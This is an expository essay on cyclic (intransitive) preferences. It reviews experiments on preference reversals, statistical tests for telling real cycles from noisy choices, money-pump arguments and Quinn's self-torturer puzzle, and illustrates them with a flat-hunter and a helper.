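- A: a 30% chance of £8 and another 30% chance of £7.90
- B: £5.50 for certain
- C: a 60% chance of £8

Suppose the person weights chances as in the earlier example, but values each prize at its amount in pounds. A scores 0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × 7.90 = 6.36, B scores 5.50, and C scores 0.6 × 8 = 4.80. She takes A over B and B over C. But when she compares C with A, she notices that C gives the same overall chance of a prize and never pays less, so she takes C, although A has the higher score.

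Some theorists saw such cycles as a flaw in prospect theory that a better formula could remove, and the later version of the theory never produces them. Starmer instead treated the cycle as a prediction to test, and the experiment in *Cycling with Rules of Thumb* (1999) produced strong evidence of it.

Using the same descriptions throughout doesn't remove this cycle, because each gamble already has the same description in every question. The pairing changes, and that determines whether she notices that one gamble is plainly better. Describing A instead as a 60% chance of about £8 removes the cycle. A's score then drops to just below C's, and she ranks the gambles B, C, A. A helper has good reason to prefer this description, since hardly anyone would defend taking A over C.

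### Choosing and pricing

The best-known inconsistency of this kind appears when people choose between two bets and also put a price on each. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. The students chose between pairs of bets, in which one bet offered a better chance of winning and the other a bigger prize, and later bid for each bet separately. Many who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern now known as preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggested that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. If they don't adjust far enough, they overprice the bet with the bigger prize.

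In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), Grether and Plott found reversals in experiments they had designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. Real money seemed to make reversals more common, though later work has questioned the measure used in that comparison. Experience may reduce them more than money does. Humphrey cites a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu in which people felt the consequences of their answers in each round, and the reversals disappeared after several rounds.

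A preference reversal looks like a cycle when a sure sum between the two prices is added as a third option. Suppose someone chooses an 80% chance of £10 over a 25% chance of £40, but prices the safer bet at £7 and the riskier one at £10. If those prices reflect what she would choose, she would choose the riskier bet over a certain £8, and a certain £8 over the safer bet. Since she also chooses the safer bet over the riskier one, her preferences would form a cycle.

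However, she has made only one of these three choices, and we inferred the other two from her prices. If we let her choose between £8 and the riskier bet and she takes the £8, she has no cycle. She ranks the £8 first, the safer bet second and the riskier bet third, and she asked too much for the riskier bet.

In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) therefore asked people to make the missing choices. They attributed nearly two-thirds of the reversals they diagnosed to overpricing the riskier bet, and no more than 10% to intransitivity. They explained the overpricing by scale compatibility, the idea that people give more weight to money when their answer is a sum of money.

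A second study applied the same method to delayed payments. People chose between pairs such as $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years, and stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each. Many chose the sooner payment but put a higher price on the later one. *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals* (Li and Loomes, 2022) reprints the counts. In 104 cases the experimenters' cash sum happened to fall between the two prices, and the experimenters used the choices involving that sum to diagnose the reversal.

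| Choices involving the cash sum | Diagnosis | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Later payment over cash, cash over sooner payment | Intransitive | 16 |
| Cash over both payments | Later payment overpriced | 57 |
| Both payments over cash | Sooner payment underpriced | 12 |
| Sooner payment over cash, cash over later payment | Both mispriced | 19 |

On this count, only 15% of the reversals were real cycles of choice, and the rest came from mixing choices with prices. Researchers widely accepted this diagnosis, but Li and Loomes point out that it left out the other 192 reversals because the cash sum fell outside the two prices. It also could not record overpricing of the sooner payment.

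Li and Loomes give an example of how the method can miss a cycle. Suppose someone's choices imply that she values the later payment at £925 today and the sooner one at £875, but she prices them at £1,250 and £1,150. Choosing directly between the two, she takes the sooner payment. The method uses only cash sums between her prices, such as £1,200. She prefers £1,200 to either payment, so the diagnosis is that she overpriced the later one. But if she had been offered £900, she would have chosen the later payment over the £900, the £900 over the sooner payment, and the sooner payment over the later one.

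To find such cycles, Li and Loomes took the pair of payments described above, changed the dollars to pounds and asked every question four times. The payments were hypothetical, and 122 people took part online. They chose between the two payments, priced each one, and chose between each payment and eleven cash sums from £400 to £1,400. Li and Loomes used the choices involving cash sums to estimate how much immediate cash each person found as good as each payment.

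They could compare all the measures for 102 people, 70 of whom chose the sooner payment at least three times out of four. When measured with prices, 47 people showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. When measured with choices alone, 38 still showed the usual reversal and two showed the opposite. These 38 people violated weak stochastic transitivity, like the person in the example. Ignoring differences of £25 or less between the two cash values left 29 people with the usual reversal and one with the opposite, so small errors in the estimates don't explain most of the cycles.

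The prices were still distorted relative to the choices. Of the 102 people, 94 priced the later payment above the value implied by their choices, and 84 did the same with the sooner payment. The average excess was £608 for the later payment and £366 for the sooner one. Pricing therefore favoured the later payment, as Tversky and colleagues had claimed, but most of the reversals didn't depend on it.

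Li and Loomes also asked the questions about cash with all eleven sums in one ordered list. People took £1,400 over the sooner payment 432 times out of 464 in the list, compared with 396 times when the question appeared alone. They took £400 only 45 times in the list, compared with 106 times alone. The layout affected their answers, but reversals were as common as before, with 40 in the usual direction and two in the other.

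The prices may be more reasonable than the choices. On average, the choices imply that £1,600 in 18 months is worth £879 today, which means demanding a return of about 49% a year. The average price of £1,245 implies about 18%, which is closer to the returns people ordinarily encounter. Li and Loomes suggest that choices may lead people to discount the future too heavily, in which case the apparent overpricing is partly a correction. A helper who traces an inconsistency to pricing still has to decide whether to go by the prices or the choices.

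The effect of framing on intransitivity depends on which frame the experimenter changes. Replacing prices with choices removed about a fifth of the reversals in Li and Loomes's experiment, far fewer than the earlier diagnosis implied, though they tested only one pair of delayed payments and the fall may be larger elsewhere. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, also found fewer reversals in choice tasks than in pricing tasks, both in markets and when people decided alone. Adding percentages to the discs cut the estimated share of people with cycles from about 6% to between 1% and 2%, which is a larger proportional fall, but few people had cycles to begin with. Holding the frame fixed therefore reduces cycles but doesn't reliably remove them. Some of the remaining cycles may still be mistakes, as Li and Loomes's participants said in 57% of their direct choices that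 they only "probably" preferred the payment they picked.

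## Telling a real cycle from noisy or shifting choices

A helper should rule out slips and changes of mind before treating a cycle as part of what someone wants. Researchers have argued about how to do this since the 1980s.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the flat-hunter ranks the flats A, B, C from best to worst but answers each question wrongly 20% of the time. She picks A over B, B over C and C over A if she gets only the last question wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8%. The opposite cycle requires two wrong answers and has a probability of 3.2%, so she gives some cycle 16% of the time. But if the helper asks all three questions twice, the flat-hunter gives the same cycle in both rounds only 1.7% of the time.

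Now suppose she never slips, but her ranking shifts among ABC, BCA and CAB, the rankings of the three friends who voted on the flats. She holds each a third of the time. In the long run she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although she has a consistent ranking at every moment. If she keeps one ranking for all three questions, her answers never form a cycle. If a new ranking comes up at random before each question, they form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A 8 times in 27, and the opposite cycle once in 27.

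Finally, her preferences may really form a cycle, with the same 20% chance of a slip on each question.

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Any cycle in one round | Same cycle in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks A, B, C and slips 20% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% | 16% | 1.7% |
| Random new ranking for each question | 67% | 67% | 33% | 33% | 9% |
| Lasting cycle, slips 20% of the time | 80% | 80% | 20% | 52% | 26% |

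Someone with a lasting cycle is about 15 times as likely to repeat a cyclic pattern of choices as someone with a fixed ranking who makes mistakes. Overall choice frequencies are harder to interpret, because shifting rankings and a lasting cycle both make a person choose C over A more often than not. Yet for decades the main tests of transitivity used only those frequencies.

### Tests based on choice frequencies

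Tversky reported that five of his eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity by more than chance would explain. Iverson and Falmagne (1985) pointed out that his test compared the size of each violation with a standard reference distribution, which is wrong for a rule made up of inequalities. With the right distribution, only one student's violation was significant. Few researchers noticed the correction, and Regenwetter and colleagues found fewer than 25 citations of it, compared with more than 600 of Tversky's paper over 20 years.

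In 2005 Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson reanalysed the data with Bayesian methods and supported Tversky's conclusion. But Regenwetter and colleagues point out that the 2005 analysis didn't consider the possibility that a person shifts between consistent rankings.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate that possibility with a student who meets his adviser three times a week. The adviser chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. The student doubts her rationality until she explains that she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearest place. Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, but her preferences on any given day are transitive because she ranks the places by distance.

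They therefore prefer a different test, the triangle inequality. Writing p(A,B) for the share of occasions on which someone chooses A over B, it requires

$$p(A,B)+p(B,C)-p(A,C)\le 1.$$

To see why, take a single moment, when she has one ranking. If the ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C, and the left side is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If it doesn't, at most one of the first two terms is 1, so the left side is at most 1. The average over moments is therefore also at most 1. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, while the lasting cycle in the table gives 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4.

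People can also violate the inequality while obeying weak stochastic transitivity. Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C 70%, which gives 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, above the limit of 1. An adviser with the same first two percentages who always picked the nearest place would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, however often she changed buildings.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight students, six had choice frequencies that broke the inequality for at least one set of three gambles, but only one did so significantly. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, who chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three different sets. One set was Tversky's, adjusted for inflation, another offered equal average payoffs, and the third offered prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Only two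 of the 54 resulting sets of choices broke the inequality significantly, no more than the two or three expected by chance. However, both came from the same student, who failed clearly with both kinds of cash gamble. Chance failures would rarely fall on one person, so this student may well have had a cycle.

They also tested 107 sets of pooled answers, including data from May, Loomes and colleagues, Humphrey, and Roelofsma and Read. Only four significantly violated the inequality. The pooled answers are therefore compatible with everyone in each group having a ranking, but they don't show that everyone did.

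Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, argues that neither test can settle the question. In his first example, someone always ranks the options A, B, C, but mistakenly chooses against that ranking 10% of the time between A and B, 10% between B and C, and 30% between A and C. Her choices violate the triangle inequality although her preferences are never cyclic, and her choice frequencies are the same as the second adviser's. In the other example, someone's preferences form a cycle a third of the time, the opposite cycle a third of the time, and the ranking A, B, C the rest of the time. She chooses A over B, B over C and A over C two-thirds of the time each, so she easily passes both tests even though her preferences are cyclic two-thirds of the time.

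His examples show that the triangle inequality works as a test of shifting rankings only if people rarely choose by mistake, and that passing it is weak evidence of transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues' results still count against the common claim that Tversky's gambles reliably produce strong, steady cycles. A steady cycle would violate the inequality by a wide margin, and the team estimated that their test would detect about 77% of violations drawn at random.

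### Asking the same question twice

Loomes and colleagues, who asked each question only once, had relied instead on the imbalance between the two directions of cycle. Sopher and Gigliotti (1993) replied that mistakes can produce such an imbalance if some questions are harder than others. Suppose everyone ranks three gambles in the same order, but chooses wrongly 10% of the time when comparing neighbours in the ranking and 20% of the time when comparing the top gamble with the bottom one. Then about 16% of people (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2) would make choices that form one cycle, and about 1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.8) would form the other, which is close to what Loomes and colleagues found for the triple described earlier. In reality people rank gambles differently, but the example shows that an imbalance can arise even if nobody has cyclic preferences.

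Sopher and Gigliotti repeated the experiments and found that consistent rankings plus random errors could explain the answers. However, their model assumed there were no real cycles, so it treated every cyclic answer as a mistake. The model fit the answers only with some error rates above 25%, which is high for choices between simple gambles.

Birnbaum's true-and-error model estimates the error rate without assuming that preferences are transitive. The experimenter asks every question twice in a short session. The model assumes that real preferences stay fixed during the session, so if someone changes her answer, at least one of the two answers was a slip. If she slips on a question with probability e, and her slips are independent, her two answers disagree with probability

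$$2e(1-e).$$

For example, if 18% of the pairs of answers disagree, the error rate e is 10%. Each question can have its own error rate, and real preferences may change between sessions.

With three options there are eight possible patterns of preference, made up of six rankings and two cycles. The model assigns a probability to each pattern and uses them to predict how often people will give each combination of answers in the two rounds. The predicted share of people who give the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A both times is

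$$q_{\text{cycle}}(1-e_1)^2(1-e_2)^2(1-e_3)^2+q_{ABC}(1-e_1)^2(1-e_2)^2e_3^2+\dots$$

Here each q is the share of people who really have that pattern, and the error rates are for the choices between A and B, B and C, and A and C. The first term covers people who have the cycle and never make an error. The second covers people who rank the options A, B, C and make an error both times they choose between A and C. Six more terms cover the other patterns. To test transitivity, the researcher fits the model twice, once freely and once with the shares for both cycles set to zero, and checks whether the restriction makes the fit significantly worse.

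Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, applied this method to the Warwick students, who had answered every question twice. He found convincing evidence of cycles in three of the eleven triples, all in the direction opposite to the one the likelier-winner rule predicts. He estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of the students had the cycle in those three triples. His estimates for cycles in that direction averaged 18% across all eleven triples. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, replied that these results generally supported the original evidence, and that he and Pogrebna had never committed to a direction.

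The 51% estimate is less secure than it looks because it comes from the triple in which 26 students repeated their cycle, one of two triples that the model fits badly. In the first round 59 students gave the cycle, but in the second only 39 did, whereas the model predicts about the same number each time. Between the rounds, the students had ranked the three gambles in each triple, which required a consistent order. Birnbaum notes that this may have affected their preferences. If it did, some students stopped giving the cycle once they had thought about all three gambles together. Even so, 26 repeated cycles out of 100 are far more than slips would normally produce.

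To find out whether individuals cycle consistently, Birnbaum gave four of the triples, including the three with convincing evidence, to 24 students in California. They answered online in 30 short sessions over less than two hours, choosing between the gambles in each pair 60 times. He excluded two students who answered almost at random. Of the remaining 22, seven showed significant evidence of cycling at least some of the time on at least one triple. Only two had a cycle as their most common pattern.

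One of these students gave the same likelier-winner cycle on 110 of 120 occasions for two of the triples, and the same consistent ranking on 113 of 120 occasions for the other two. No plausible rate of slips or shifting rankings could produce those answers. Another student mostly gave rankings in the first 21 sessions, then gave the same cycle every time in the last eight. Both frequency-based tests would have classified this student as transitive, which supports Birnbaum's complaint about those tests.

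The same study gives good evidence that people's rankings shift. Fourteen of the 22 students appeared to change their real preferences during the sessions, and 21 of the 22 tended to give more similar answers in sessions that were closer together. This is a problem for Regenwetter and colleagues' significance test, which treats repeated answers as independent. Cha, Regenwetter and colleagues defended the frequency-based approach in 2013, though they conceded that it misdiagnoses some of Birnbaum's hypothetical cases. They also argued that Birnbaum's own model either assumes independent answers or can't be tested. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013), Birnbaum replied that only the errors have to be independent, and that data can contradict this assumption. The data contradicted it for three of the 22 students, including the one who switched to a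 cycle.

Birnbaum estimated that about 14% of his students' preference patterns across the four triples were cycles, compared with 44% among the Warwick students. For the triple where an estimated 51% of the Warwick students had a particular cycle, only 2% of Birnbaum's students had it. Birnbaum's display listed the payoffs in columns and settled every gamble with the same draw, which should have made regret more likely. The lower share of cycles is further evidence that regret didn't cause the Warwick cycles, but it also shows that finding many cycles in one group doesn't guarantee finding many in another.

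### Using response times

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (2024), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani add evidence from how long people take to answer. People usually decide faster and make fewer mistakes when they have a strong preference than when they are nearly indifferent. So if mistakes cause most cycles, at least one choice in a typical cycle should be slow.

They checked this in two existing data sets. In the first, from Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people made 960 choices each between simple gambles. In the second, from Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people in a brain scanner chose 20 times between the gambles in each pair from a scaled-up version of Tversky's set. People violated weak stochastic transitivity along 20.6% of the possible cycles in the first data set and 15.4% in the second. Every choice along the cycle was fast in 54% of the violations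 in the first data set and 90% in the second. A choice counted as fast if the person's average time for it was below their median time for all choices.

This is only a rough check, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also derived a stricter one. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between x and y. For any deadline t, count the occasions on which she chose x before the deadline and the occasions on which she chose y before it. If x is at least as common as y for every deadline, and strictly more common for some, the method infers that she prefers x. In symbols, it requires

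$$p(x,y)\,F_{xy}(t)\ge p(y,x)\,F_{yx}(t)\quad\text{for every }t,$$

where $F_{xy}(t)$ is the share of her x choices that she makes within time t, and $F_{yx}(t)$ is the same share for y.

The method relies on three main assumptions. On each occasion she has some strength of preference s, which is positive when she favours x and negative when she favours y. The stronger the preference in either direction, the faster she answers. And random noise makes s vary around her underlying preference without pushing the average up or down. Answering before a deadline then means having a strength above some cut-off c, so the condition says that strengths above c in favour of x are at least as common as equally large strengths in favour of y. Since the average strength is

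$$\int_0^\infty \big[P(s>c)-P(s<-c)\big]\,dc,$$

it can't be negative, whatever the shape of the noise. If the inferred preferences form a cycle, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call it a revealed transitivity violation.

Under these assumptions, the method can also rule out shifting rankings. Suppose that in each of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the top option has a utility of 2, the middle one 1 and the bottom one 0. The flat-hunter prefers A to B by 1 point in two of the rankings, and B to A by 2 points in the other. She picks A more often, but she is quicker when she picks B, so the method doesn't show that she prefers A. More generally, if the gaps between A and B, B and C, and C and A come from a utility function at any moment, they add up to zero. Their averages then add up to zero too, so they can't all be positive.

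Two people in the scanner illustrate the difference. One chose $500 at 29% over $475 at 32% on 55% of occasions, $475 at 32% over $450 at 35% on 80%, and $450 at 35% over $500 at 29% on 60%. These choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, but the response times didn't support the last preference, so the cycle may be noise. The other chose $400 at 41% over $425 at 38% on 65% of occasions, $425 at 38% over $450 at 35% on 90%, and $450 at 35% over $400 at 41% on 60%. This person's response times supported all three preferences. The second cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one Tversky predicted, because it favours the better chance in close comparisons and the bigger prize in the distant one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found that cycles of this kind were among the most frequent.

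| | Davis-Stober data | Kalenscher data |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles with every preference inferred | 20.8% | 54.3% |
| Share of those that were revealed violations | 19.2% | 13.8% |
| Share of weak stochastic transitivity violations that were revealed violations | 19.2% | 39.6% |

These figures are all averages across people. Multiplying the first two rows suggests that the method confirmed a violation in roughly 4% of all possible cycles in the first data set and 7 or 8% in the second. Both percentages are lower bounds, because the method is often inconclusive. For most of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity, the response times don't show whether they are noise or real cycles.

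Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the evidence conclusive and say that no model of noisy transitive preferences can explain it. That is true only of models in which response times depend on strength of preference in the way they assume. The adviser who always picks the nearest meeting place is a possible counterexample. She only has to remember which building she is in, so she may take equally long over every answer. If she does, then by any deadline she will have chosen the alumni centre over the library twice as often as the reverse, and likewise for the other two pairs. The method would count her as having a real cycle. If her response times depended on utility differences, she would answer faster when comparing the nearest place with the farthest than when comparing two places next to each other in her ranking, but people who follow a simple rule may not show this pattern.

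The results are still good evidence that slow, uncertain answers don't cause all cycles, but they don't show that people would stand by these preferences. People in the scanner averaged about 1.5 seconds per choice, and someone can apply a rough rule quickly and consistently without having thought about its consequences.

### How common lasting cycles are

Estimates vary partly because researchers count different things. Counting cycles can be especially misleading. Regenwetter and colleagues imagine someone who prefers larger numbers to smaller ones, from 0 to 101, with a single exception. Her preferences contain one three-number cycle if the exception is that she prefers 0 over 2, but a hundred such cycles if she prefers 0 over 101. The percentages from the response-time study are shares of overlapping cycles like these, so they can't be read as shares of people or choices.

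Regenwetter and colleagues found one clear case of cyclic preferences among 18 people. Birnbaum found seven among 22, though most of the seven cycled only some of the time. Birnbaum had picked triples of options that had already produced many cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues used gambles that were also reputed to produce cycles, but their test misses some cycles. Neither sample is large enough for a precise estimate, and both studies probably overstate how many people would cycle over options that weren't chosen to produce cycles.

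A broader test is less reassuring about consistency in general. In *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) tested each person's choices against all the assumptions of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice between gambles. For the vast majority of people, departures from independence, the assumption economists have mostly blamed for the theory's failures, were small compared with departures from ordering, monotonicity or both. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change which of them a person prefers. Ordering means that preferences are complete and transitive, and monotonicity means preferring gambles that give better chances of larger payoffs.

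This result doesn't show how much of the problem was intransitivity, because someone can violate monotonicity without having a cycle, as five of Birnbaum's students did. They usually chose a certain $8 over equal chances of $10, $9 and $8. Apparently they always took the gamble with the narrower range of prizes, which is a poor rule but gives a consistent ranking.

How people take in the options also seems to matter. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that used Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical approach and showed each choice on a single display. Some people violated transitivity, but many more of the choices were consistent with it when the display helped people combine each option's features into an overall impression. This fits the idea that cycles come from comparing options feature by feature.

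### What each explanation means for a helper

A helper can't ask the flat-hunter the same question 60 times, but a few repetitions help. Suppose that one person in 20 has a lasting cycle over options like these, everyone else has a fixed ranking, and everybody makes a mistake on 20% of choices. If she gives the same cycle in two rounds, the chance that it is real is about 44%. A third identical round raises it to about 77%. If people make mistakes on only 10% of choices, two rounds give about 81%. These figures assume that she answers afresh each time instead of repeating what she remembers saying, so the helper should mix in other questions and change the order of the flats.

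The timing of the questions matters too, as it does in Birnbaum's model. If her answers change within one sitting, she is probably making slips. If they agree within each sitting but differ between days, her ranking has probably shifted.

If her apparent cycle comes from slips, she still has a ranking that the helper can find. If she slips 20% of the time, her most common answer to a given question over five rounds will match that ranking about 94% of the time. If she keeps changing her answer about two flats, she may be close to indifferent between them, and choosing the wrong one would then make little difference to her.

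If a ranking shifts, the helper should find out what it depends on. Someone arranging a meeting with the adviser only needs to know where she is teaching that day. If the flat-hunter is choosing a year's lease and can say how much better one flat is than another on each kind of day, the helper can weight those differences by how often each kind of day occurs and add them up. As with the shared snack, this gives a ranking even if a majority vote, counting each day as one vote, would produce a cycle.

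If the cycle is real, repeating the same questions will make the helper more certain of it but won't help decide which lease to choose.

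## Whether a cycle harms the person who has it

A helper who has confirmed that the flat-hunter's cycle is real may want to help her get rid of it. That would make sense if the cycle harms her, and the usual argument that it does is the money pump.

### The money pump

Suppose she has reserved flat C but hasn't moved in. The letting agent offers to switch her reservation to B for £10. She prefers B to C, so she pays. He then offers her A for another £10, and she pays again. Both swaps seem to save her money, since each cuts her rent by £100 a month. Finally he offers her C for £10, and because she prefers C to A, she pays a third time. She now has the reservation she started with and is £30 poorer.

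The story goes back to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, who credit Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation with inspiring it. In their version, a department head offers a Mr S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart and the higher salary when they are $1,000 apart. The department head charges him $25 to move from the assistant post to the associate one and another $25 to move to the full professorship, then offers him the assistant post again, at a price.

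Davidson and colleagues objected first that such preferences make a rational choice impossible, since Mr S., like the flat-hunter, has no best option. In the money pump, he also suffers a loss that he would recognise himself. Even without knowing which job is best for him, we can see that he would be better off with the same job and more money.

The argument needs four premises about the flat-hunter:

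1. She will pay something to swap a flat for one she prefers.
2. She judges each swap on its own.
3. She doesn't foresee the later offers.
4. The flat C she ends with is, to her, the same as the flat C she began with.

It is hard to deny that she would pay something. Gustafsson (2022) reasons in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if she prefers B to C, she must prefer it by some margin, so she should accept some fee, perhaps a tiny one, to swap C for B. Whether she ends up with the same flat depends on timing. If she lived in each flat for a month, she would get something for her money, like the person who travels between Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. The pump works best if all three swaps happen before she moves in. Most of the dispute, though, has been about whether she would foresee the series of swaps.

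### Looking ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that someone who can see which offers are coming may refuse to trade. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) works out what a person would do if she knew all three offers in advance and reasoned backwards from the last, a method called backward induction. If the flat-hunter held A when the last offer came, she would pay to swap it for C. Swapping B for A would therefore leave her with C and £30 poorer. She would rather have B and be £10 poorer, so she would refuse that swap. This makes it safe for her to swap C for B, and she does. Foresight therefore stops the pump after one trade, and she ends up with a flat she prefers to the one she started with, even after paying £10.

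However, Rabinowicz also found a pump that foresight doesn't stop. Suppose she knows that the agent will make exactly three offers and will repeat any offer she refuses. If she accepts once, she ends up with B, if twice, with A, and if three times, with C again. She will accept the last offer whatever she holds by then, because it is always for a flat she prefers. At the second offer, she knows she will accept the third, so accepting now means she ends up one flat further along the series than if she refused, and she prefers that flat too. The same reasoning applies to the first offer, so she accepts all three and loses £30.

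This assumes that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. That is a lot to assume, since an irrational choice is some evidence that she will make another. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) offers an alternative, and Gustafsson's book describes a pump that avoids the assumption. In that pump, the flat-hunter would again start with C, and the agent would make her up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepted one.

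| Offer, in order | If she accepts | If she refuses, she will end up with | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £10 to keep C | C, £10 poorer | A | Accept |
| Swap C for A, free | A | B | Accept |
| Swap C for B, free | B | C | Accept |

The table is easiest to read from the bottom. If the last offer came, she would take B. If she refused A, she would end up with B, which she likes less, so she would accept A. If she refused to pay £10 for C, she would end up with A, and she prefers C even at that price. So she pays £10 for a flat she could have kept for free by refusing every offer. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which a person pays more than $1,000,000, provided that adding a small sum such as a penny to every option wouldn't change her preferences.

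She could escape all of these pumps by deciding at the start to keep C and sticking to that decision, which the philosopher Ned McClennen calls resolute choice. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if the person can pick out an option worth choosing when she sees all the options together, and vicious if she can't. Resolute choice is easier for a flat-hunter with a benign cycle, because she can pick out a flat to stick with.

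Gustafsson rejects this escape because he thinks only the options still open to someone should affect her choice. If she reaches the last offer, she can have B for nothing and prefers it to C, so an earlier decision gives her no reason to refuse. Rabinowicz likewise denies that rationality requires her to be resolute. But a helper who wants to keep her from losing money only needs resoluteness to be possible.

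### What the argument establishes

Even a money pump that works against someone with perfect foresight doesn't show that the flat-hunter is likely to lose money. Gustafsson says his argument isn't meant to show this. It is meant to show that cyclic preferences are irrational, on the principle that preferences are irrational everywhere if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation. The argument holds however unlikely that situation is, but the likelihood matters a good deal to a helper worried about harm.

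Rabinowicz doubts that the argument proves even that cyclic preferences are irrational. He compares the flat-hunter to someone who has good reason to expect that brainwashing will make her too sceptical about some claim. A bookmaker who offers her one set of bets now and another after the brainwashing can guarantee himself a profit, because her opinion will change in a way she already distrusts, but her present opinion is still well founded. Someone might similarly have good grounds for each preference in a cycle, and the risk of exploitation would then be a drawback of having those preferences but not evidence against them.

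A person also doesn't need a ranking to be safe. In *On money pumps*, Cubitt and Sugden (2001) formally define invulnerability to a money pump and show that behaviour can be invulnerable while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Such behaviour can also meet a second requirement, which they call maximal opportunism, so a person can be safe without passing up every opportunity. They have to add two further conditions to maximal opportunism to derive choices that fit a ranking.

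### Attempts to exploit people

Experimenters have run money pumps on people, though they started from preference reversals. In the earlier example, a person chooses an 80% chance of £10 over a 25% chance of £40, but prices the safer bet at £7 and the riskier one at £10. An experimenter can sell her the riskier bet for £10, exchange it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buy that back for £7. She then has no bet and is £3 poorer.

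Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, put people through trades of this sort whenever their choices and prices conflicted. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, summarise the results. People who faced the same bets again, and lost money each time their answers conflicted, quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit. They also applied the lesson to new bets.

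Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found in 2003 that the lesson even carried over to hypothetical lotteries over experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People corrected themselves mainly by lowering the prices they put on the long shots. In 2007 Cherry and Shogren got similar effects by teaching people about money pumps with made-up examples, without taking their money.

These experiments are good evidence that people stop giving exploitable answers once they see what those answers cost them. They are weaker evidence on whether cycles harm anyone in ordinary life. Chu and Chu compelled people to make the trades, so nobody who got suspicious could walk away. The trades also exploited preference reversals, which needn't involve a cycle of choices.

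Loomes and colleagues argue that people outside the laboratory usually meet transparent money pumps only in confidence tricks. They think people protect themselves more by following simple rules, such as not responding to unsolicited offers on the doorstep or by email, than by having consistent preferences. Their own experiment used repeated markets in which nobody ran a money pump on the participants. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but preference reversals didn't fade. People apparently don't lose enough from this inconsistency in ordinary trading to correct it.

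The flat-hunter is probably in more danger from someone who controls the order in which she compares the flats. Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, point out that if she drops each flat as soon as she rejects it, the order determines which one she takes. An agent who wants to let C, the most expensive flat, can get her to take it without lying or charging a fee, by showing her A and B first. She drops B, then compares A with C and takes C. She pays £1,100 a month for C without ever comparing it with B, which she would have preferred.

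It is less clear that she has lost anything. A different order would have led her to A or B, and she would have preferred some other flat to that one too. The agent has gained, but we can't tell from her preferences alone that he gained at her expense.

### Cycles that may be reasonable

A cycle can also do serious harm without an exploiter. In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn published a puzzle about a man he called the self-torturer. The man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may go up one setting and collect $10,000, but he may never go back down. Every step seems worth taking, yet the highest settings are so painful that he would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. His preferences form a cycle because he prefers each setting to the one below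 it but prefers 0 to 1,000.

Rabinowicz discusses a more everyday version. Each person who cuts across a lawn saves a little time and does no visible damage, but enough crossings spoil the lawn, and the time saved doesn't make up for it.

The self-torturer may be making a mistake when he treats each step as harmless. Davidson and colleagues considered a similar series in 1955. They argued that someone who thinks the first item is better than the last must accept that at least two neighbouring items differ, even if they can't see a difference between any two neighbours. Gustafsson adds that people can sometimes detect such differences indirectly. For example, if coffee with one lump of sugar tastes different from coffee with three, but coffee with two lumps tastes the same as coffee with three, a person can tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart by comparing each with the three-lump cup.

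Even if this is right, it doesn't settle which step the self-torturer should refuse. Quinn advised choosing a reasonable stopping point in advance and keeping to it. That would prevent the harm even if the man still preferred each setting to the one below.

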